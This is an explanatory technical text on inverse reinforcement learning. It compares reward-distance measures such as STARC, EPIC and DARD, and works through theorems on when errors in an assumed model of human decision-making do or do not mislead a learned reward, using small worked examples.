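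Abdel Sadek and colleagues rank several measures by strictness. The weakest checks only whether the best action under the inferred reward is also good under the true one, so the agent that put soup first would pass. A stricter measure compares the Boltzmann policies of the two rewards and would detect that pasta and liver had changed places. The strictest compares the reward values themselves, which brings back the problem of scale. A useful distance should reflect every difference that could change a preference and no others.

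### The STARC distance, step by step

Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (short for "standardised reward comparison") to do this for a given environment. The changes to a reward that preserve the policy order are potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. STARC removes these differences and measures what is left. There are many STARC distances, and the steps below follow the one Skalse and Abate use.

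**Canonicalise.** Take all the reward functions that shaping and redistribution can produce from R, and choose the one with the smallest ordinary length. In the lunch example, the person is in the same state before and after every meal, so shaping can only add the same number to all three dishes. Redistribution does nothing, because each choice has only one possible outcome. The shortest version is the one whose entries average zero, so we subtract the mean, 5/3, from each entry:

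(3, 2, 0) → (4/3, 1/3, −5/3)

(2, 3, 0) → (1/3, 4/3, −5/3)

**Normalisation** divides each result by its length, which is about 2.16 in both cases. This removes differences in scale and leaves (0.62, 0.15, −0.77) and (0.15, 0.62, −0.77). A reward that gives every policy the same value has length zero after the first step and stays at zero.

The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between the two results. They are 0.65 apart, so the STARC distance is about 0.33. Halving puts the distance on a scale from 0 to 1, because two opposite vectors of length 1 are 2 apart.

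Geometrically, each reward function is now an arrow of length 1, and the distance depends on the angle between the arrows. The arrows for the two lunch rewards are about 38 degrees apart. The next table compares the true reward, (3, 2, 0), with four inferred ones. "Full optimisation" means the agent follows the best policy under the inferred reward.

| Inferred reward | Ordinary distance | STARC distance | Normalised regret after full optimisation | Worst-case normalised regret |
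|---|---|---|---|---|
| (300, 200, 0) | 357 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3, 0) | 1.41 | 0.33 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| (3, 0, 2) | 2.83 | 0.65 | 0 | 8/9 |
| (−3, −2, 0) | 7.21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### What a small distance guarantees

The last column considers every pair of policies, including those that are not optimal under either reward. Suppose the person currently has soup every day, and the agent considers switching to pasta two days in three and liver one day in three. Under the inferred reward (2, 3, 0), both policies are worth 2 per day, so the agent is indifferent between them. The true value falls from 3 to 4/3, a loss of 5/3. Dividing by the range of 3 gives 5/9, and no other pair gives a larger loss.

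Full optimisation would have led to a regret of only 1/3. The broader test matters because real training often stops before that point, and the policies it passes through can be worse than the fully optimised one.

Write J for expected return under the true reward R, and J' for expected return under the inferred reward R'. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever J'(π') ≥ J'(π),

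J(π) − J(π') ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d(R, R')

If the inferred reward ranks π' at least as high as π, then moving from π to π' loses at most U times the distance, as a share of the total range. So a small distance guarantees a small normalised regret.

They call a distance complete if it also gives a bound in the other direction. There must be a constant L greater than zero such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J'(π') ≥ J'(π) satisfies

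J(π) − J(π') ≥ L × (max J − min J) × d(R, R')

If a distance is complete, a large value always means that a large loss is possible. Completeness also requires a distance of zero between any two rewards that each give all policies the same value. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. This makes STARC a natural choice for theorems about how much misspecification IRL can tolerate.

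The constants depend on the environment, and a guarantee with a large U may be of little use. In the lunch example, a distance of 0.33 corresponds to a worst-case loss of 5/9, so U must be at least 1.7. The proofs also cover only the worst case. The reward (3, 0, 2) is twice as far from the truth as (2, 3, 0), yet it causes no regret after full optimisation as long as soup is available.

STARC also measures distance for one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. At the fork, repairing the bridge raises the distance between the true reward and the S'-redistributed reward from 0 to 1. Changing the discount factor to 0.5 does the same for the true reward and the shaped reward. A STARC distance calculated in the training environment therefore does not resolve Hong and colleagues' concern about adversarial test environments. Researchers can calculate the distance in a new environment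 if they know that environment.

### Why EPIC and DARD give weaker guarantees

Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that would work without knowledge of the environment's transition probabilities. Their EPIC distance (for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison") first removes potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S') ]

Here S and S' are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving state s, it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

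Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of optimal policies:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function. K measures how badly the chosen transitions cover the ones the optimal policies produce. The bound holds even in environments the agent has never seen, a guarantee STARC does not offer, but it can be very loose. With uniform coverage in a world of 100 states and 4 actions, the general limit on K is 40,000.

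Skalse and colleagues object that the bound compares regret with the size of the reward function instead of with the range of returns. A reward function can be large even when the agent's choices make little difference to the return. At the fork, adding 1,000 to the reward for a dry crossing and subtracting 4,000 from the reward for the marsh leaves the average unchanged, because 0.8 × 1,000 = 0.2 × 4,000, so the road is still better by 1. Suppose a second reward function has the same two large changes but makes the bridge slightly better than the road. The large entries dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance between the two functions is close to zero. EPIC is therefore not sound, because an agent that follows the second function has a normalised regret of 1 under the first.

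EPIC is not complete either, since it can assign a nonzero distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. Gleave and colleagues had already explained why no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the agent's actions affect neither the next state nor the reward, all policies are equally good and no reward error can cause regret. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment first.

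Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) introduced DARD, the "dynamics-aware reward distance", in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* to address a practical problem with EPIC. To remove shaping, EPIC needs rewards for transitions between arbitrary pairs of states, including impossible transitions; their example is a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function was not trained on such transitions, so the rewards it assigns them are likely to be arbitrary. DARD instead uses a model of the environment to sample next states that can follow from the current one. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, they found that DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

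Wulfe and colleagues didn't prove a regret bound for DARD, and Skalse and colleagues show that it is not complete. In their counterexample, an agent moves around a loop of three states whatever it does. Two reward functions differ only on impossible transitions, so they rank all policies identically. The DARD distance between them is still positive, because one term in its formula uses those transitions.

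### Measuring reward distance in practice

Skalse and colleagues tested how well these distances track regret in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions using 223 measures, and calculated regret for optimal policies only. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance built with the same norms. A different choice of norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. Changing the norms in EPIC lowered its correlation to 0.052, so a choice that looks minor in the theory can determine whether a measure tracks regret.

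In large environments, the distance between rewards has to be estimated. Skalse and colleagues use a version of the first step that scores each action by how much better or worse it is than a fixed policy, such as acting at random. At the fork, this gives +0.5 for the road and −0.5 for the bridge. An algorithm can learn these scores from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimates put five hand-written rewards in the expected order, but the values were inaccurate. On this version's scale of 0 to 2, a shaped copy of the true reward came out at 0.90 instead of 0, and the negative of the true reward came out at 1.71 instead of 2. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards, but they are too rough to use in the regret inequality.

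Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, also object to the amount of computation required. Estimating a policy's value takes many rounds of computation, which they argue partly defeats the purpose of a distance meant to avoid training a policy. Because the policy is fixed and needs no optimising, this takes less computation than full training, but it can still take a lot. Their own distance, SRRD, modifies EPIC for cases where the data cover few transitions. For example, a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that can only step to neighbouring squares experiences fewer than 400. They tested SRRD in settings from small grids to the game StarCraft II and found that it was better at grouping rewards inferred from the same agent.

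Others compare rankings of whole behaviours. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores a learned reward by how closely its ranking of sample trajectories matches the true one. Ranking whole trajectories is useful because, as *LEMUR* (2026) points out, a learned reward may correlate well with the true one state by state and still put complete behaviours in the wrong order. The fork with the two large entries is an extreme case of this.

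All of these comparisons need the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, therefore recommends distances for datasets that contain it. Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human data, or comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the ones that agree. Agreement is weak evidence if all the methods use the same wrong planner model, because they may make the same mistake.

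Even a hand-written "true" reward may not describe what people want, so a policy can have low regret under that reward and still not do the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) looked at policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk and crawl. Nine of 67 scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and two of the paper's authors judged all nine unnatural. With only those two raters the study is small, but two scripted policies reached similar scores by hopping backwards and by rocking on the spot.

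### Low training error, high regret

Developers most often check a learned reward on data similar to its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a given data distribution that covers everything the agent could do, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. It also proves that for any expected error above zero, however low, there are data distributions that allow high regret. The cause is distribution shift, since an agent that optimises the learned reward may seek out situations that were rare in the data. Similar problems remain when training penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy.

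The lunch example can show both results. Suppose the agent learns from people's ratings of past meals, of which 60% were soup, 39.9% were pasta and 0.1% were liver. It learns the correct values for soup and pasta but gives liver a 4 instead of a 0. Its average error over those meals is very small, at 4 × 0.001 = 0.004, but it then orders liver every day, so its normalised regret is 1.

The agent can prefer liver to soup only if it misjudges the difference between them by at least 3, which means an average error of at least 0.003 on these data. Preferring pasta to soup would require a much larger average error. An average error below 0.003 therefore guarantees zero regret. The rarest meals in the data determine how accurate the agent must be. If only one meal in 10,000 had been liver, the same guarantee would require an average error below 0.0003.

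Later work puts this dependence into formulas. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies generative models trained on an imperfect reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It bounds regret by the product of a constant, the variance of the reward error on the data, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor depends on how well the data cover the outputs of both the trained model and a model trained on the true reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a simpler method, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its bound on regret grows with the largest error in the learned reward, not the average. In the lunch example, the largest error is 4 and the average is 0.004.

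In IRL, unlike in learning from ratings, what a person avoids is also evidence. A Boltzmann model that gave liver a 4 would predict that the person eats it most days, and the records would quickly contradict it. This check works only in states that the person reaches. At β = 1, the walker at the fork slips into the marsh on about 5% of trips. At β = 5, the walker chooses so consistently that this happens only about once in 750 trips. If there were a safe and a dangerous way out of the marsh, an agent watching the more consistent walker would have almost no evidence about which one the walker prefers. The weighted model error would also barely increase if the planner model were completely wrong about what this walker does in the marsh.

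## Which errors in the planner model do no harm?

An agent can be wrong about how a person makes decisions and still rank every policy correctly. Suppose the person who values soup at 3, pasta at 2 and liver at 0 is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, but the agent assumes β = 1. The person orders soup on 87.9% of days, pasta on 11.9% and liver on 0.2%. The log odds of soup against pasta are 2, and of soup against liver 6. Because the agent assumes β = 1, it takes these log odds to be differences in reward. Choices reveal only differences, so it can set liver to 0 and infer rewards of 6 for soup and 4 for pasta. Every difference is twice its true size, but the agent still ranks policies in the same order and correctly orders soup.

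The model error here, measured by KL divergence, is 0.094. In the delayed-reward example, the model error was smaller for the person with a discount factor of 0.93, at 0.086, yet the agent's regret was 0.81. The size of a model error therefore doesn't determine whether it does harm. In 2023 Skalse and Abate worked out which errors are harmless for each of the three standard planner models.

### Robustness to misspecification

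Whether an error in the planner model does harm depends on what the inferred reward has to get right. Skalse and Abate study two definitions of equivalent rewards. Under the looser definition, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same best policies, which is enough for an agent that will find a best policy and follow it. The stricter definition requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which also protects an agent that stops training early or has to choose between second-best options.

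As before, f is the planner model the agent assumes and g is the process that really produces the behaviour. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
3. For every reward R, some reward R' satisfies f(R') = g(R).
4. f and g are different functions.

Condition 1 guarantees that any reward R₁ the agent might infer from the person's behaviour is equivalent to the person's true reward R₂. This must hold for every reward the person might have, so a single counterexample is enough to exclude a g.

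Although the agent's model f is assumed to be wrong, Condition 2 requires that the agent would succeed if f were right. This excludes success by luck. Suppose each person prefers either soup or pasta, strongly or mildly, and the agent only needs to identify their favourite. According to f, people with a strong preference always order their favourite, and people with a mild preference alternate between the two dishes. Under the true behaviour g, everyone always orders their favourite. The agent then identifies every favourite correctly, but only because nobody alternates. If someone did, the agent could not use f to infer which dish they preferred. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate use an abstract version of this case and argue that such a g would have to be designed around the blind spots of f.

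Condition 3 excludes behaviour that f cannot explain with any reward. For example, a Boltzmann model cannot explain a walker who never takes the bridge. When f cannot explain the behaviour, what the agent infers depends on its algorithm, so no general guarantee is possible. Condition 4 only restricts the word "misspecification" to cases where f is wrong.

Together, conditions 1 and 3 also limit which people an agent can learn from. If two rewards lead the person to behave identically, the agent will infer the same reward in both cases, and that reward must be equivalent to both. The person must therefore behave differently under any two rewards that are not equivalent. Someone who always orders soup doesn't reveal whether they prefer pasta or liver, so no planner model is robust to perfectly optimal behaviour under the stricter demand.

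### The central theorem

Let t be a function that alters reward functions, and call it harmless if t(R) is always equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate prove that a model f that meets condition 2 is robust to a different process g if and only if there is a harmless t with

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R

In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. In the opening example, t doubles the reward, because a person with β = 2 behaves just like a person with β = 1 who cares twice as much about lunch.

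To prove this, suppose first that g(R) = f(t(R)) for a harmless t. If the agent infers R₁ when the true reward is R₂, then f(R₁) = g(R₂) = f(t(R₂)). By condition 2, R₁ is equivalent to t(R₂), which is equivalent to R₂ because t is harmless. So R₁ is equivalent to R₂, which gives condition 1. Condition 3 also holds, because the reward t(R) explains g(R) under f.

For the other direction, suppose that f is robust to g. Take any true reward R. By condition 3, some reward R' satisfies f(R') = g(R). Let t(R) be one such R'. By condition 1, R' is equivalent to R, so t is harmless. By construction, g(R) = f(t(R)), which completes the proof.

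The theorem lets us find every harmless error by listing the changes to the reward that preserve what matters and applying f to the changed rewards. Any other error will mislead the agent for at least one reward the person might have, or produce behaviour that f cannot explain.

Skalse and Abate also prove that summarising the behaviour can't make an agent robust. If the full policies under f and g are the same for two non-equivalent rewards, then any summary of those policies, such as the most common action in each state, is also the same.

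### Allowing some error in the reward

Equivalence doesn't measure how far apart two rewards are, so in 2024 Skalse and Abate replaced it with a distance between rewards and a tolerance ε. Conditions 1 and 2 now require R₁ and R₂ to be at most ε apart. Suppose that f predicts the same behaviour for two rewards only when the distance between them is zero. Then f is robust within ε to a different process g if and only if g(R) = f(t(R)) for some function t that moves no reward by more than ε.

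The proof follows the same steps. The inferred reward R₁ is at distance zero from t(R₂), which is at most ε from the true reward R₂, so by the triangle inequality R₁ is also at most ε from R₂. If f itself left an ambiguity of size ε, the two errors could add up to 2ε.

With the STARC distance, which is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically, a tolerance of zero gives back the stricter demand. For larger tolerances, Skalse and Abate describe the permitted alterations in a longer paper. For ε below 0.5, t may apply any amount of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling, together with one other change of limited size:

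length of the change ≤ sin(2 arcsin ε) × length of the canonical reward

For small ε, the factor is about 2ε. The canonical lunch reward has length 2.16, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows a change of up to 0.43. Suppose the pasta is next to the till, and the person chooses as if it were worth 2.4 instead of 2. The agent then infers rewards of 3, 2.4 and 0, and their STARC distance from the true reward is only 0.07.

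But the limit has to hold for every possible reward. Someone who cares a tenth as much about lunch has rewards of 0.3, 0.2 and 0. If the till adds the same 0.4 to pasta, this person chooses as if pasta were worth 0.6, and the agent orders the wrong dish. The theorem covers a bias towards pasta only if the bias shrinks with the person's preferences, or if the agent can rule out preferences that weak.

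### What each standard model can withstand

The table gives the exact results from 2023. In every case, the agent has the right transition probabilities and discount factor, because none of the three models is robust to an error in either.

| Assumed model | Harmless behaviour if only the best policies matter | Harmless behaviour if the whole policy order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Every action has positive probability, and the most common actions in each state are exactly the best ones | Boltzmann-rational with any β |
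| Causal entropy | Any behaviour the model predicts for a reward with the same best policies | Causal entropy with any α |
| Optimality | None | None |

Under the looser demand, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to a very wide class of behaviour. It infers values from how often a person chooses each action, so the most common action in each state gets the highest value. Suppose a person orders soup on 50% of days, pasta on 10% and liver on 40%, perhaps because liver is the special twice a week. With β = 1 and the value of soup fixed at 3, the agent infers 1.39 for pasta and 2.78 for liver. Both values are badly wrong, but soup still has the highest inferred value.

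This covers most kinds of random error, but not a bias strong enough to make a worse action the most common one. That is why regret in the delayed-reward example jumped when the share of waiting crossed 50%. The most common action can also be hard to identify. If a person takes the better of two actions 52% of the time, the agent needs about 2,500 observations in that state before the observed share is two standard errors above half.

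The looser demand is still stricter than necessary in one respect. If soup and pasta are equally good, it requires the person to order them equally often. If the person orders soup slightly more often out of habit, the agent discards pasta, which counts as a failure even though the agent loses nothing.

If the whole policy order matters, far less is harmless. The agent that ranked liver above pasta will again go wrong when the soup runs out. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model is then robust to an error in β and to nothing else. By the central theorem, the only candidates are combinations of shaping, redistribution and scaling. Shaping and redistribution leave Boltzmann-rational behaviour unchanged, so only scaling remains. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as multiplying β by c:

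exp(β × c Q⋆(s, a)) = exp(cβ × Q⋆(s, a))

The agent will still recover the right order if the true β depends on the person's reward function, as when someone chooses more carefully because they care more about the outcome. But it is not guaranteed to do so if β varies from state to state. Suppose a person eats in a quiet canteen on half of all days and in a noisy one on the rest. Each offers two dishes, and the better dish is worth 1 more than the other in the quiet canteen and 2 more in the noisy one. The person chooses with β = 2 in the quiet canteen but with β = 0.5 in the noisy one, because the noise is distracting.

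The log odds are then 2 × 1 = 2 in the quiet canteen and 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the noisy one. An agent that assumes β = 1 throughout infers differences of 2 and 1, when the true differences are 1 and 2. It still picks the better dish in both places. But if it can reserve the better dish in only one of them, it will choose the quiet canteen and give up the larger gain. Attention that varies with the situation is therefore harmless only under the looser demand.

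**Causal entropy.** Under the stricter demand, the causal-entropy model is robust only to errors in α. Multiplying the reward by c gives the same policy as dividing α by c. A higher α means more random behaviour, so an error in α has the opposite effect on the inferred rewards from the same error in β. An agent that assumes α = 1 while watching a person with α = 2 infers rewards half their true size.

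The looser requirement permits more behaviour, but Skalse and Abate found no simple description of what it permits and did not state it as a theorem. It doesn't permit all Boltzmann-rational behaviour. If the lane at the fork has two equally good pavements and the marsh has a reward of −6.5, the road is worth 9 and the bridge 8.5. A Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 then takes the road on 62% of trips. If the walker is modelled as a causal-entropy agent with α = 1, the choice of pavements raises the road's soft value to 9.62, so a share of only 62% implies that the bridge is worth 9.12. Planning with ordinary values, under which the road is worth 9, then sends the walker over the bridge, for a regret of 0.5.

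The opposite mistake is also possible. If the marsh has a reward of −1.5, the bridge is worth 9.5, but a causal-entropy walker with α = 1 still takes the road on 53% of trips because it has two pavements. An agent that assumes the walker follows the Boltzmann model infers that the road is better, and its regret is again 0.5. The two models use similar formulas and often predict similar behaviour, but using either one to infer the rewards of a person who follows the other can lead to regret.

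The optimality model fails the stricter demand even when it is correct. Like the walker who always takes the road, an optimal planner doesn't reveal how the other options rank. With three dishes, the model can only show which dish or dishes are best, which gives seven possible answers, while there are infinitely many policy orders. Suppose soup is worth 3 and liver 0. If pasta is worth 2, having it every day is as good as having soup two days in three and liver on the third. If pasta is worth 1, it is only as good as soup one day in three and liver on the other two. The policy order differs, but the optimal planner chooses soup every day in both cases. Some rewards that put soup first are almost 0.87 apart in STARC distance, so the model also fails the tolerance version unless the tolerance is so large that the guarantee means little.

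Under the looser demand, a correct optimality model works if the person orders every dish that ties for best. Each of the seven possible answers then corresponds to one set of best dishes. A harmless alteration has to keep that set the same, so it also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. By the central theorem, no process g that differs from the correct one can be harmless. For example, if a person who prefers soup orders pasta once by mistake, the agent concludes that the two are equally good.

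The Boltzmann and causal-entropy models can tolerate some errors because their predictions depend on the scale of the reward, which does not affect the order of policies. Skalse and Abate argue that the predictions of many other models should also depend on scale. Suppose that a model's predictions do not depend on scale and that the model is continuous, so small changes in the reward cause only small changes in predicted behaviour. Shrinking any reward towards zero would then leave the predicted behaviour unchanged while bringing it ever closer to the behaviour predicted for a reward of zero. The model would therefore have to predict the same behaviour for every reward. To be useful, a continuous model must depend on scale for some rewards, although in principle these could all be close to zero.

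### When the scale matters

An error in β is harmless only if the agent does not combine the inferred reward with other reward terms. Suppose the canteen adds a surcharge to soup, and the agent knows that this lowers the person's reward for soup by 1.5. Soup is now worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so pasta is better at 2. The agent that inferred 6, 4 and 0 calculates 4.5 for soup and 4 for pasta, so it orders soup, and its regret is 0.5.

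Skalse and Abate note that we can choose the definition of equivalence to suit the later use of the reward. If the agent may have to add any known cost to the reward, two rewards are equivalent only if they differ by shaping and redistribution, since any other difference would change the order of policies for some cost. These are exactly the changes that don't affect a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour, so no harmless change to the reward alters the Boltzmann model's predictions. The model therefore isn't robust to any error, including an error in β, just as the optimality model isn't under the looser demand.

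Adding up the rewards of several people causes the same problem. Suppose Ann and Ben have to share a dish. Ann prefers soup by 1 and chooses with β = 2, while Ben prefers pasta by 1.5 and chooses with β = 1. Pasta gives the higher total reward. But an agent that assumes β = 1 for both mistakes Ann's consistency for a stronger preference. It infers that she prefers soup by 2, which outweighs Ben's 1.5, and orders soup.

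Other evidence about the same person can also fix the scale. Suppose the agent knows from a questionnaire that soup is worth 3 and liver 0, and only has to infer the value of pasta. It assumes β = 1, but the person again chooses with β = 2. No value for pasta fits all three observed shares, because the person chooses soup over liver more often than β = 1 predicts. The maximum-likelihood estimate reproduces pasta's share of 11.9%, but it is 1.05 instead of the true value of 2. If the agent can then arrange either pasta every day or soup and liver on alternate days, it will choose to alternate, which is worth 1.5 per day, even though pasta is worth 2.

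## Can an arbitrarily small error ruin the inferred reward?

Four theorems show that a small error in the planner model can cause a large loss. Hong and colleagues proved one, which concerns an agent with a fixed, finite set of observations. Skalse and Abate proved the other three, which hold even with unlimited data. All four describe worst cases, so how much they matter for real people depends on how each worst case comes about.

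### A bias hidden around the observed actions

The theorem by Hong and colleagues applies when the person chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any planner model, any finite dataset and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, a person could stay within that limit in every state and for every reward and still lead the agent to a badly wrong reward parameter. The theorem also requires every action in the dataset to have the highest probability density under the person's true reward, so that the result doesn't depend on an unlucky sample.

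The proof uses the difference between density and probability. The probability density of a person's choices can be extremely high in a tiny interval even if the person rarely chooses from it.

Suppose a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives the reward

r(a) = a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

The unknown parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, and the best choice is a = θ. The agent assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and sees a single choice, 0.99. Its model gives this choice a density of about 1.57 if θ is close to 1 and about 0.59 if θ is close to 0, so the agent infers a θ close to 1. (Hong and colleagues put the observed choice at exactly 1, but there the reward is zero for every θ below 1, so a number just under 1 works better.)

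The person follows the same Boltzmann model with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, the density in a tiny interval around 0.99 is about a billion times what the model predicts. If θ is in fact that low, the agent will pick a number near 1 on the person's behalf, which gives a reward near 0, when the best choice would give almost 1. An agent whose model included the exception would infer a θ below 0.001 from the same observation.

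If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person chooses from it about once in 1,700 decisions, and the KL divergence between the person and the model is only about 0.012. Narrowing the interval brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without changing what the agent infers.

The general proof puts an interval around each of the n observed actions. Under the true reward, it raises the density inside these intervals to the highest value the planner model gives anywhere. The divergence grows with the total width of the intervals, so the proof keeps it below ε by making each interval's width proportional to ε/n. The construction works for any true parameter, including one far from the parameter the agent infers.

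The theorem states that the squared error exceeds half of the largest possible squared distance between two parameters, which is slightly too strong. If the observed choice is 0.5, the agent infers θ = 0.5, and no true value can be more than 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. In general, the proof guarantees a squared error of at least a quarter of the maximum, to within an arbitrarily small margin, which is still large.

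Hong and colleagues doubt that the case would arise in practice, because the person's bias has to occur at exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset. These actions are also a poor guide to what the person usually does, since the person rarely chooses the numbers just outside each interval, however similar they are to those inside it.

The order of the construction also matters, because the proof starts with the data and then designs a person to fit them. Someone who chooses from the critical interval once in 1,700 decisions would seldom produce the misleading observation. If one decision in 1,700 fell in any of ten such intervals, the chance that ten decisions in a row would all fall in them would be about 1 in 10³². With a large sample from the person in the example, the agent would infer a θ close to 0, because nearly all the choices would fit its model.

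The same trick fails on a short menu. To make liver the most common of three dishes, a person has to order it on more than a third of all days, which raises the KL divergence noticeably if the model predicts that liver is rare. The theorem shows that a small KL divergence can't by itself protect an agent that learns from a finite dataset of continuous actions, but it gives little reason to expect this failure with any particular person.

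### Opposite preferences, almost identical choices

Skalse and Abate's first negative result concerns people whose policies are always close to what the planner model predicts, and it doesn't depend on the dataset being finite. As before, let f be the agent's model and g the person's real planner. Suppose that, for every reward R, the policies f(R) and g(R) are at most δ apart, measured for example by the Euclidean distance between their action probabilities. Suppose also that f can explain every policy that g produces. The desired guarantee is that, for every such g, the inferred reward is within ε of the true one.

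They prove that this guarantee holds if and only if the model keeps distant rewards apart:

if d(R₁, R₂) > ε, then the distance between f(R₁) and f(R₂) is greater than δ

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose two rewards, R₁ and R₂, are more than ε apart, but f predicts policies for them that are at most δ apart. Let g swap these two policies and agree with f on every other reward, so that g never differs from f by more than δ. When the person's reward is R₁, the agent sees f(R₂) and infers R₂, which is more than ε from R₁.

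The condition is also sufficient. If the agent infers R₁ from a person whose reward is R₂, then f(R₁) = g(R₂), and g(R₂) is at most δ from f(R₂). The policies f(R₁) and f(R₂) are therefore at most δ apart, so the two rewards can't be more than ε apart.

When d is the STARC distance, no continuous planner model meets the condition for any δ above zero and any ε below 1. Even rewards that rank policies in opposite orders can therefore lead to nearly identical policies. This result covers the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, which are both continuous. The optimality model is not continuous, but it also fails the condition for small ε, for the reasons given earlier.

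Suppose a slot machine has two arms, worth 10.02 and 10. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 pulls the first arm 50.5% of the time, and would pull it 49.5% of the time if the values were swapped. The two rewards are at the maximum STARC distance of 1, but the behaviour they produce differs by only one percentage point. If the gap between the arms shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002, the difference in behaviour falls to a tenth of a percentage point, while the STARC distance stays at 1.

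The proof follows the same pattern. It takes a reward and its negative and shrinks both towards zero. The two rewards still rank policies in opposite orders, but a continuous model has to predict nearly the same policy for both.

Skalse and Abate show that the agent can't avoid the problem by requiring reward functions to have a minimum size, or even a fixed size. Potential shaping can add a large amount to both rewards without affecting any choice, as the shared value of 10 does in the example. The rewards (10.02, 10) and (10, 10.02) both have a length of about 14.2, but only the difference of 0.02 within each affects behaviour.

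An ordinary habit can have the same effect as the artificial-looking swap in the proof, which changes the policies for only two particular rewards. Suppose a person always treats the second arm as if it were worth 0.04 more than it is. This habit never changes the choice probabilities by more than one percentage point, whatever the arms are worth. But if the first arm is worth 10.02 and the second 10, the person pulls the first arm 49.5% of the time, and the agent concludes that the second arm is better.

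If someone prefers the first arm by 1, the same habit lowers how often they pull it from 73.1% to 72.3%, and the agent still infers the right order. The habit reverses the inferred preference only when the true preference for the first arm is smaller than 0.04.

So the result is catastrophic only relative to the difference in reward between the two arms. The agent that picks the worse arm has a normalised regret of 1 because it makes the worst available choice, but it loses only 0.02 per pull. Someone who cares about absolute losses could accept this error, though over a thousand pulls the loss would still be 20.

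Skalse and Abate point out that a perturbation can also come from sampling, because the agent estimates the policy from a finite number of choices. If the person pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time, it takes about 40,000 pulls before that share is two standard errors above half. After 10,000 pulls, the chance that the person has pulled the worse arm more often is still roughly 16%. Even an agent with the right planner model can therefore infer the reverse of the person's preference when the person is nearly indifferent.

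One bad pair of rewards is enough to make a model "not robust", so a model might fail the definition even if the agent would do well for almost every person. How common bad pairs are depends on whether the error is in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

### A discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99

Some planner models make predictions that don't change under potential shaping with the discount factor they use. All three standard models have this property, and Skalse and Abate expect any model with exponential discounting to have it. They prove that a model with this property isn't robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, for any tolerance below 0.5 in STARC distance. The result requires only that some action in the environment affects where the person goes next, because otherwise nobody ever has to choose between an earlier and a later reward.

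Their example has three states. From the start, a person can go directly to the end or visit a middle state first. Suppose the direct route is worth 1 and the detour gives no reward at all. Now add 0.99x to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract x from the reward for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two changes cancel:

0.99x − 0.99 × x = 0

At 0.98 they don't:

0.99x − 0.98 × x = 0.01x

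The detour is like a loan: the person receives 0.99x now and loses x one step later. A person with a discount factor of 0.99 gains nothing from it, but a slightly less patient person gains an amount that grows with x. The table shows the value of the detour; the direct route is worth 1.

| x | Reward for entering | Reward for leaving | Detour at 0.99 | Detour at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
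| 10 | 9.9 | −10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 99 | −100 | 0 | 1 |
| 200 | 198 | −200 | 0 | 2 |

The loan x has to be greater than 100 to overturn the direct route's advantage of 1. In general, it has to be greater than the advantage divided by the gap between the discount factors. If the gap were 0.001, the loan would have to exceed 1,000. The theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards, so a large enough loan always exists, however small the gap.

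Suppose a person has the rewards in the last row and a discount factor of 0.98, while the agent assumes 0.99. To this person, the detour is worth 1 more than the direct route, and they take the detour 73% of the time. From this, the agent infers that the detour is better by 1 at a discount factor of 0.99. If 0.99 is the right factor for judging the person's interests, the direct route is better by 1, so the agent, which always takes the detour, has a normalised regret of 1.

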